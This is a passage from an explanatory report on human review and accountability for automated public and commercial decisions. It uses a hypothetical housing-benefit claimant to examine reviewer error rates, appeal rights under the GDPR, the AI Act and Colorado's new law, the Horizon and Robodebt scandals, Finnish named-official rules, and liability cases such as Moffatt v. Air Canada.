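The reviewer accepts 98% of the system's correct recommendations, but there are 19 of these for every wrong one, so even a small tendency to interfere does a lot of damage. To increase the number of correct decisions, she has to catch errors at more than 19 times the rate at which she reverses correct recommendations. She could do this by catching more than 38% of the errors while still reversing 2% of the correct recommendations, or by still catching 30% of the errors and reducing her wrong reversals to below about 1.6%.

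| What changes | Correct before review | Errors caught | Sound results reversed | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 15 | 19 | 946 |
| She catches half the errors | 950 | 25 | 19 | 956 |
| The system makes 100 errors | 900 | 30 | 18 | 912 |
| The system makes 10 errors | 990 | 3 | About 20 | About 973 |
| She sees only 100 doubtful cases, with 30 of the 50 errors among them | 950 | 9 | About 1 | About 958 |

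A reviewer who improves the decisions of a poor system makes those of a very good one worse. An agency that improves its software without changing its review process may therefore find that the reviews have begun to do harm. Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases helps, provided the agency can identify them. If the system makes a mistake on Leila's claim but gives it a high confidence score, the claim will not be sent for review.

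Counting correct decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad. If all 1,000 recommendations are refusals, the reviewer grants the benefit to 15 people who were entitled to it and 19 who were not. A legislature might accept that, because losing a home is worse than the state overpaying someone for a few months. If all 1,000 are approvals, the same reviewer stops 15 improper payments and denies the benefit to 19 people who were entitled to it. That is a good reason to have officials review refusals and let approvals take effect without review, as long as the agency has some other check on fraud.

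### Does requiring oversight do harm?

Green concludes that rules on oversight can do more harm than good, because they make governments comfortable with systems they should not be using. A legislature worried about a flawed algorithm requires a human to oversee it and is then reassured, even though the overseer cannot fix the flaw.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew about concerns that the score was inaccurate and biased, but it relied on judges' discretion to deal with them and required that a list of warnings accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. If it may,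 the court needed to decide whether the score was good enough instead of relying on judges' discretion.

He also argues that these rules move blame from the people who choose a system to those who operate it, which turns Elish's moral crumple zone into policy. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. The detective had been careless, but the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

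Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight," which works in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works. It would then publish the justification and could not start until the public had been able to review it and a democratic process had approved it. If the evidence was lacking, the agency could not use the algorithm, with or without human review.

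For housing benefit, the agency might have to run the system on old claims, have case workers review the results, and report how many errors the workers caught and how many they introduced. This test would have exposed the problem with irregular pay before the system refused Leila. It would also put the duty on the people who can change the software.

The proposal also has weaknesses. Green demands evidence that overseers can do their job, but there is little evidence that a council or a public consultation can judge an algorithm either. Agencies may learn to write convincing justifications, and approval by an elected body would give a bad system more legitimacy than a case worker's signature does. A system that worked well in a test can get worse when the economy or the law changes, so somebody has to keep checking it after approval. These problems seem easier to manage than the ones Green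 identifies, mainly because an institution, unlike a single reviewer, can measure thousands of decisions.

### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight say that most of the failures come from bad arrangements. They argue that when an agency gives people a score, no other information and no time, the resulting mistakes don't show that people are poor overseers. Article 26 of the AI Act reflects this view by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, and the Allegheny workers show what people can do when they have most of these.

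Green accepts that the limits of oversight are still an open question. There is some experimental support for having the reviewer write down a preliminary decision before she sees the system's. Leila's case worker would then read the payslips with no "refuse" on the screen, and a difference between the two decisions would prompt her to look again. This is more work, because she has to assess the whole claim herself. An agency could manage it for refusals that would make someone lose their home, but hardly for every claim.

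Other remedies seem to have limited effect. The studies Green reviews found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty. Organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those same people to monitor the machine. Automation also takes away the practice that kept them skilled. A case worker who has not decided a claim from scratch for five years will find it harder to see what is wrong with one.

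Formal authority to override a system may not be enough, because officials can still be afraid to use it. If overriding the system requires a written explanation and agreeing takes one click, a tired official is likely to agree. Extra work doesn't always stop people, though. The Allegheny workers overrode scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. An agency could remove most of the difference in effort by asking for a short reason either way.

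Of the four conditions, only testing would show an agency whether the others are working. Airports already test their X-ray screeners by inserting images of fake weapons and recording who spots them. A benefits agency could similarly mix old claims whose correct answers are known into its case workers' normal work, without letting the results affect real claimants. It would learn how many errors the case workers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change, the two figures needed to judge whether review helps.

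Managers should be accountable for those figures, since they set the workload and choose the software. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors with ninety seconds per claim and 60% with ten minutes, the agency knows how much the extra time helps. If ten minutes makes no difference, the agency needs a better system or a different kind of check. A regulator could ask for the same figures from a Californian employer that says it has met SB 947's oversight requirement.

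## How can a person challenge an automated decision?

To challenge an automated decision, a person has to find out that an automated system was involved, learn the reasons for the decision, correct any factual errors and reach a reviewer who can change the result. If that fails, they need to go to court. Laws in the EU, Brazil and Colorado cover many of these steps, but people seldom use such rights. In private Medicare plans in the United States, for example, patients appeal only about one in nine refusals, although they win most of the appeals.

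### Knowing that a system took part

Leila's refusal letter might carry the agency's letterhead and an official's printed name but not show that software had picked March as the month that counted. Michigan's fraud notices carried the agency director's name even when MiDAS had made the decision without human involvement.

Under the GDPR, organisations that make solely automated decisions must tell people so, usually around the time they collect their data. They tend to do this in a paragraph of a privacy notice, which Leila would have seen months before the refusal, if at all. The AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027.

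Colorado's new law requires an explanation after an adverse decision, when the person has a reason to read it. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with this narrower law. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions from 1 January 2027 on jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. A deployer must give notice before using a system, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must send them a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days.

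These duties apply whenever the system's output "materially influences" the decision, so they still apply when a case worker signs the decision. California's rules, which start on the same day, are narrower. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a business decides without real human involvement, and they exclude public benefits.

Colorado's law also has gaps. It exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model left Leila's payslip out of its summary and the case worker then refused her, she might never hear that a model had been involved. The law also exempts technologies used for fraud prevention, so an agency could argue that a system like MiDAS is exempt. And although the law covers public benefits, it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include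 state agencies.

The start date is not quite certain either. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January.

### Getting reasons

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the woman, whom the court papers call CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

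An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough to CK. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had complied, although the firm had told CK nothing more since the ruling. She went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and to contest the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

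Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU rejected such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may still have to argue about a document she cannot read, and she depends on the regulator having someone who can understand it.

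It is harder to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her test the firm's account. The CJEU did not give people a general right to that much information, but it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it disclosed to her differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

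Under this judgment, the agency might tell Leila only that a lower March income would have changed the result. It would help her more to know that the program uses only the latest month in the tax register. The agency actually applied this principle, so she has a good argument that it must tell her. However, the right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, so if a case worker had seriously considered her claim, she would need to rely on a different law.

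Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for such cases. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. The Act must list the system as high-risk, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Like Article 14, Article 86 would probably not help Leila if the software only applied rules that people wrote. It also entitles her only to an explanation, not to a review of the decision.

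It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that it took effect on the general start date, 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part, so a deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027.

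Colorado goes into much more detail about what a refusal letter should contain. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a company to name the main reasons for a refusal, such as a credit score and length of employment, rather than simply cite its internal policies. If the company relied on a risk score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that cannot explain how its system influenced the decision would be breaking the rules.

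In one of the draft's examples, which is close to Leila's case, an organisation refuses someone help with the costs of buying a home and explains in the model letter that her income is above the programme's limit of $75,000. From a letter like this, Leila would learn that the agency thinks she earns more than 2,000 euros a month. She normally earns 1,700, so she might suspect a mistake. If she asked for more information, the agency would have to name the tax register as its source, but the example does not suggest that it would have to mention March.

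The department revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. Business groups think the draft demands too much. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions go beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

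### Correcting the facts

Leila has nothing to correct, because the tax register accurately records the 2,300 euros her employer paid her in March. The agency's mistake was to treat that month as typical.

The GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds on them and have errors fixed. Colorado's law will let them correct personal data that are "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate", but not opinions, predictions or scores. These rights would be enough if the employer had reported the back pay twice, but Leila needs to add the fact that 600 euros of the money was for earlier months.

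Robodebt falls somewhere in between. Mia's yearly income of A$26,000 was right, but the A$1,000 a fortnight that the system calculated from it was wrong for every fortnight of the year. In the EU she could at least demand to see such a figure, because the CJEU treats data that a company generates about a person as that person's data. In Colorado, an organisation might try to call it a prediction or a score, though an estimate of past earnings is not clearly either.

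Correction and review also overlap. Under Colorado's August draft, a company that refuses someone because information is missing must tell them what it needs, but it doesn't have to accept that information until they ask for a human review.

### Reaching a reviewer who can change the result

Colorado's demanding definition of "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer with training and the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which in Leila's case would include her payslips. The reviewer must also know the system's limitations and main factors, and must not "default to the system output". The Allegheny County screeners noticed wrong scores under similar conditions.

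But a company only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define that phrase or set a deadline for finishing a review. California lets businesses either allow people to opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it, with exceptions for some decisions on hiring and admissions.

Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to help. If the agency's manual defines "monthly income" as income in the latest month, a case worker who reads every payslip will still have to refuse Leila. Leila needs a reviewer with the authority to question the agency's reading of the law, or at least to refer the question to someone who can.

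Brazil has debated whether the reviewer has to be a person. Article 20 of its 2018 data protection law, the LGPD, originally gave people a right to have "a natural person" review decisions made solely by automated means. The government removed those words by decree before the law took effect. Congress put a version of them back in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and the veto stood. The government argued that human review would burden companies, especially start-ups, and make credit harder to assess. The right to a review remains, with no rule on who must carry it out.

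Some Brazilian lawyers still think a human must do the review, because a review by the program that made the decision would be pointless. The history of the text weighs against their reading, but their objection is reasonable. If the agency ran Leila's claim through the same software again, it would get 2,300 euros again. A language model that read her payslips might do better, so an automated review is easier to defend now than it was in 2019. The reviewing system would still need the power to depart from the first result, and someone would have to be accountable for it.

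### Four types of procedure

Legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), classify procedures for contesting a decision in two ways. First, a law can fix the steps and deadlines, which they call a contestation rule, or set only a general standard and leave the process to the organisation. Second, it can provide only a procedure or also give people substantive rights, so that they know what counts as a wrong decision. Together, these two distinctions give four types, which some well-known laws illustrate.

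| | The law fixes the steps | The organisation designs the process |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly procedure | US copyright law: a platform restores a removed post after a valid objection, unless the copyright owner sues | GDPR Article 22: a person may contest an automated decision |
| Substantive rights too | US credit card law: the statute lists billing errors and sets deadlines for resolving them | Europe's "right to be forgotten": search engines must remove results that are, for example, irrelevant or excessive |

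The credit card law is probably the best model for housing benefit. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within 90. A similar law might give the agency two weeks to have a person review a refusal, and treat basing a refusal on one unusual month as an error. Leila would then know what to argue and when to expect an answer.

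Fixed rules work less well when nobody can list the possible errors in advance. A legislature can foresee irregular pay, but not everything that a trained model might learn. A general standard covers unforeseen errors, but it lets the organisation decide how hard it is to complain. Article 22 has this weakness because it gives people a right to contest a decision without setting its own deadline for the review or listing the grounds on which they should win.

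### Access to a court

A tribunal can rule that the agency has misread "monthly income", which the case worker is not allowed to do. In the EU, people can also sue a company for compensation if it breaches the GDPR.

Colorado's law creates no new right to sue. If a company ignores someone's request for a review, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. For 2026–27, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. People can still sue under older laws, such as those against discrimination, but someone like Leila, whose only complaint is that nobody read her payslips, would have to rely on the attorney general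 to act.

Those who do reach a court may find that it trusts the computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that English criminal courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption contributed to one of the largest miscarriages of justice in modern English history.

The UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, to record its branches' takings. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). Horizon was faulty, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the convictions.

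Suppose Horizon showed that a branch should hold £30,000 and the safe contained £22,000. The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption let it treat the £30,000 as correct. In practice, this shifted the burden to the subpostmaster, who had to find evidence that the computer was wrong and that the missing £8,000 may never have existed. The records of Horizon's known errors belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

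England had the opposite rule until 2000. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the commission's conclusions were wrong. It also mentions the cover-up of a bug in the courts' IT system that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost.

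In January 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on changing the presumption. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, replied that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. The call for evidence has closed, but the government does not appear to have changed the presumption.

Returning to section 69 would mean proving that every till and phone had worked, which would waste a lot of court time when nobody doubts them. A more modest reform would make the party relying on a system disclose its known faults and test results before a court could presume that it worked. Under that rule, the subpostmasters would have seen the error records.

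Leila is in a stronger position than they were because her payslips come from her employer, not the agency's system. But someone a model rates as 83% likely to be ineligible has no document of her own that could show the rating is wrong.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the standard public insurance. These insurers often must approve a treatment before they pay for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals that year, up from 7.5% in 2019. They won 80.7% of these appeals at least in part, so appeals fully or partly overturned only about 9% of all refusals.

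Software did not make all of these decisions, and the figures do not separate out the ones it made. They also do not show that 80.7% of refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because a doctor has sent a missing document. In newer figures from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 67% of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage, and 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. These figures come from a different source, so the lower one for Medicare Advantage is not evidence of a decline.

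An agency also can't assume that people who don't appeal have no case. In its 2017 review, Michigan reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions and wrongly refuses 5,000 people. If a tenth of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 400 errors and leaves 4,600 in place.

| What changes | People wrongly refused | Appeals from them | Errors corrected | Errors left |
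|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 500 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Every such appeal succeeds | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 5,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| An audit first finds and reverses half the errors | 5,000 | 250 | 2,700 | 2,300 |

Perfect reviewers would correct only another 100 errors, because nine in ten of the people wrongly refused never reach a reviewer. The agency might also conclude from the 400 successful appeals in 100,000 decisions that its system was wrong 0.4% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

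The assumption that one in ten people appeal is rough. It is close to the Medicare figure, but that figure covers all refusals, and people who are entitled to what they were refused may appeal more often. The result does not depend much on this assumption, because 4,000 errors would remain even if a quarter of these people appealed.

### Individual rights, collective complaints and audits

Audits seem to have an advantage over individual challenges because they do not depend on anyone complaining. An auditor can compare thousands of refusals and notice that people with irregular pay are repeatedly refused, a pattern that no single claimant can see. Brazil's law links the two approaches by allowing the data protection authority to audit a system for discrimination if a company withholds an explanation on grounds of trade secrecy. The CJEU's rule on trade secrets could have a similar effect,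 because a regulator that examines a scoring method for one person's complaint may find a fault that affects everyone.

People who complain together share the cost and can obtain evidence more easily. In 2019, a group of 555 subpostmasters suing the Post Office won a High Court ruling that bugs in its Horizon accounting software had caused false shortfalls. Hardly any of them could have proved this alone. But most of their £57.75 million settlement went to legal costs and the case's funders. Group claims also do little for someone whose circumstances are unusual.

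A more basic weakness of audits is that the auditor has to know what a correct decision looks like. An auditor who accepted that "monthly income" meant the latest month would record the refusal of Leila's claim as correct. Showing that the rule itself is wrong takes a claimant with payslips, or a tribunal that listens to her. An audit also gives Leila no chance to be heard, and it may come too late to save her flat.

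An agency therefore needs appeals to discover some errors, and audits to find everyone else those errors affect. The law could require an agency that loses an appeal over a general rule to search its records for similar cases and decide them again. This duty would have forced Australia's government to act on the tribunal rulings against averaging. If Leila won, the agency would have to look for every claimant whose income had jumped for a single month, including those who never objected.

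## Who answers for a wrong decision?

The agency that used the system usually has to answer to the person it decided against, because the decision is legally the agency's own. The companies that built the system mostly answer to the agency, and only as far as their contracts require. Governments have tried to strengthen accountability with named officials, assessments before use, public registers and audits. Organisations often neglect these duties when nobody enforces them, although publicly naming and criticising them has sometimes changed what they do.

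### Six candidates for one refusal

Suppose a contractor wrote the housing agency's software, the income figures came from the tax office, and a case worker had ninety seconds to approve the refusal of Leila's application. Six people and organizations then had some control over the outcome.

| Candidate | What they controlled | Who can call them to account | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case worker who signed | The last check, if she had time for one | Her manager | Discipline, or in some countries prosecution |
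| The agency | Whether to use the system, how to test it, and how long staff had per claim | Leila, a tribunal, an ombudsman, auditors | It reverses the refusal, pays her and explains itself |
| The agency's head | Budget, staffing, approval of the system | The minister, parliamentary committees | Dismissal |
| The minister | The savings target, and the bill that left "monthly income" undefined | Parliament, voters | Resignation |
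| The developer | How the software carried out its instructions, and what warnings came with it | The agency, under their contract | It fixes the software or pays the agency |
| The data supplier, here the tax office | Whether the register showed which months the pay was for | The agency, the data protection regulator | It corrects inaccurate data |

The case worker had the least influence of the six but is the easiest to blame, since her name is on the letter. The tax office has nothing to correct, because its figure for March was right. A minister may have to resign over ten thousand wrong refusals, but is unlikely to resign over one. The developer may know best how the software fails, but it has no contract with Leila and usually owes her no explanation. That leaves the agency to answer for the decision, and only the agency can grant her the benefit.

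### Finland's named officials

Finland has tried to ensure that an automated decision can always be traced to particular people. Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, attributes this to section 118 of the Finnish constitution, which makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Anyone whose rights they violate can request their punishment and seek compensation. These remedies are of little use to a claimant if a computer refused her claim without any official's involvement.

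Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee warned in 2019 that automation must not make these provisions meaningless, and said ministries should stop proposing separate rules for each field until the government had studied the problem. According to the committee's later opinion, *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (Grundlagsutskottet, 2022), the tax authority was making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, and the social insurance institution was making about 70,000 that stopped someone's housing allowance.

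The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023. Under the amending act, *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023), an agency must record who is responsible for which task. It appoints someone to answer for the system's quality before launch, and someone to monitor its decisions and deal with errors. Someone must also check that the written rules the system applies are lawful, and then approve them. The agency then publishes a deployment decision that names who made it. For at least five years after each case, the agency must be able to show which rules the system applied and where a person took part.

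If Leila lived in Finland, her lawyer could ask who approved the choice of the latest month and why that person thought it lawful. Under Australia's rule she would also get a name, but perhaps not the name of the person who made the choice. The record of human involvement would also have shown whether anyone in Michigan decided the case that MiDAS closed in seconds.

The Finnish act avoids much of the responsibility gap that learning machines create, because it defines the system's rules as rules written beforehand by a human. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

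These rules do not, however, cover decision support. According to PRH, the patent and registration office, a decision that its system only drafts for an officer does not legally count as automated decision-making. Leila's claim would therefore fall outside the rules if a case worker pressed "refuse" after ninety seconds. The Constitutional Law Committee pointed to a similar gap for software that selects which cases an official examines, as the Dutch childcare benefits model did. Researchers quoted in the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* read every statement submitted while the government was drafting the legislation, and got the impression that the administration had set the terms.

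Personal liability may also make systems less safe. Hirvonen reviews accident research, including a railway study in which front-line staff hesitated to report incidents to superiors because of a culture of blame. An analyst who discovers that her rule has wrongly refused 200 people has a similar reason to keep quiet if she might be prosecuted. EU aviation law protects people who report safety problems, unless they acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. Hirvonen sees no real conflict with Finnish law as long as only serious failures lead to criminal liability.

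Hirvonen acknowledges that the threat may remain mostly symbolic because of the problem of many hands. If so, clear duties matter more than heavy penalties, because it is easier to show that an official never checked whether a rule was lawful than that she caused Leila to lose her flat. A study by Mäntylä, Karjalainen and colleagues for the Finnish prime minister's office also concluded that modern administration seems to need more precisely defined obligations.

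### Assessments, registers and audits

An impact assessment requires an agency to consider the harm a system could do before using it. The GDPR already requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects. The AI Act will also require public bodies that use high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but the EU has postponed this requirement too, to December 2027. Under these rules, as under Canada's Directive, the organisation mainly assesses itself. The housing agency could honestly answer every question about bias and data security without anyone asking whether a single month is a lawful measure of income.

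Many agencies use AI systems without assessing their risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) and counted 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

Public registers are supposed to let outsiders see which algorithms a government uses. The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, but the Court of Audit found that it listed only 5% of central government's 433 AI systems. Registration was not a general legal duty, and many of the systems did minor office work, so the missing entries were not necessarily violations. Still, a journalist or claimant who searched the register would have missed nearly all of the systems.

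Britain made its version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, compulsory for government departments in February 2024. Under the standard, a department publishes a record of what a tool does, why it uses the tool, and who is responsible for it. Nine months later, the Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the rule came in. By January 2025, 33 records had been published, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). In autumn 2023, 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey had already deployed AI, some of them in several ways. The numbers have grown since, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a list of the tools that departments should have registered.

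Even a complete register would have limits. An entry for the housing agency's system might accurately state that it "checks income against the statutory ceiling", but Leila would learn nothing from it about March. Registers mostly help people who already suspect a problem and have time to ask further questions.

Auditors can demand the answers. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms against basic requirements, and only three met them all. More recently, twelve national audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, compared how well their governments had prepared for AI. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) reports that all twelve countries had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Ethics often remained a set of principles that nobody could test consistently. Governments did not always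 evaluate their AI projects, and when they did, they tended to measure efficiency rather than service quality or risks.

The parallel audit assessed preparedness with more than 92 questions. It did not retest decisions, so it cannot show how many people in these countries received a wrong one. It does explain why accountability so often breaks down between the ministry and the case worker. The countries have oversight bodies, but about half lack instructions for agencies on what to test and what to do when a system fails. Every country also reported a shortage of AI experts, which makes agencies more dependent on the companies they are meant to supervise.

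### Suing over the decision

In the best-known case about an organisation's liability for its AI, Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022, and the chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

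In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for giving a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the passenger, Moffatt, could not be expected to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

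The ruling is from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but no organisation should count on the argument working elsewhere. It would be of limited help to Leila, because Moffatt relied on wrong information from a company, while Leila's case involves a wrong decision by a public body. Courts in many countries will overturn such a decision without awarding damages for it. She would probably get her benefit back, but no compensation for the flat she lost in the meantime unless she could prove some further fault.

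The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that kind of proof easier. It would have let courts order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that either had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claimants therefore still depend on each country's rules about fault and proof.

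The revised Product Liability Directive is now law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses.

This is a large change for someone injured by a faulty medical device, but it does little for people harmed by an automated decision. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, such as a lost benefit, a refused loan or a dismissal, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim either. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm. A tenant who became seriously depressed after being wrongly refused a benefit could try to claim from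 the developer, but she would have to persuade a court that software that misreads a payslip is unsafe in the product-liability sense. Countries may compensate the excluded losses under other laws.

English law relies more on contracts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sets out how that law applies to new technology. Its July 2026 statement, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that contracts will generally determine who pays when AI causes harm. Without a relevant contract, careless users and the developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable for negligence than the companies behind general-purpose models.

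Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that even with a contract, it may be hard to work out which of several companies controlled the output. The legal statement itself does not cover cases like Leila's because, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, it excludes data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

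### Where should the burden fall?

Developers can also use contracts to limit their liability. Suppose a fault in the contractor's code causes hundreds of wrong refusals, and the agency spends 900,000 euros rechecking old claims and compensating tenants who lost their homes. If the contract caps the contractor's liability at its yearly fee of 150,000 euros, the agency pays the other 750,000. A small agency that needs the software may have had no chance to negotiate a higher cap.

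The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, finds in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that powerful technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems. Deployers are often weaker, and the committee thinks they are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. UK Parliament's summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the British laws that might cover AI mostly apply when a system is deployed, and that regulators cannot test a system or block it before release.

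The committee wants an AI Bill that requires everyone in the supply chain to look for risks and prevent them, with duties that depend on their role and how serious the risk is. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations, and notes that in July 2024 the government had promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not produced a bill since.

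The AI minister took a different view, telling the committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that existing laws on liability and responsibility apply in the same way whether an organisation uses AI or older statistical methods. That is true of the legal principles, but it does not answer the complaint about bargaining power. An article by the industry body techUK, carried by WiredGov, is closer to the committee's view. It describes buyers falling back on contract law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, to manage risks that neither was designed to handle.

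Others would hold the agency responsible first. The UN human rights office says states are directly responsible when they use AI in public functions such as welfare, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. An agency chooses the tool, sets the score at which a claim is refused, decides how much time its staff have, and is the only party that hears from claimants. If the agency could send Leila to the developer, she would face a company that has never seen her file, and the agency would have less reason to test what it buys.

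The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about who must prevent harm and the other about who must answer to the person harmed. The UN office also wants states to regulate developers. A sensible division would make the agency answer to Leila in every case and let it recover the cost from a developer that had hidden a fault or failed to test. A legal limit on liability caps would help a small agency more than a general statement that responsibility is shared.

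Who could best have prevented the harm depends on the system. The committee's argument is strong for a model the agency bought that was trained on data it never saw, or for a language model that drops a payslip from its summary. It is weak for Leila's original refusal, because the meaning of "monthly income" is a question of law the agency should have settled itself. It is also weak for Robodebt, because the government chose to average incomes and no supplier could have been expected to know Australian benefits law better than the department.

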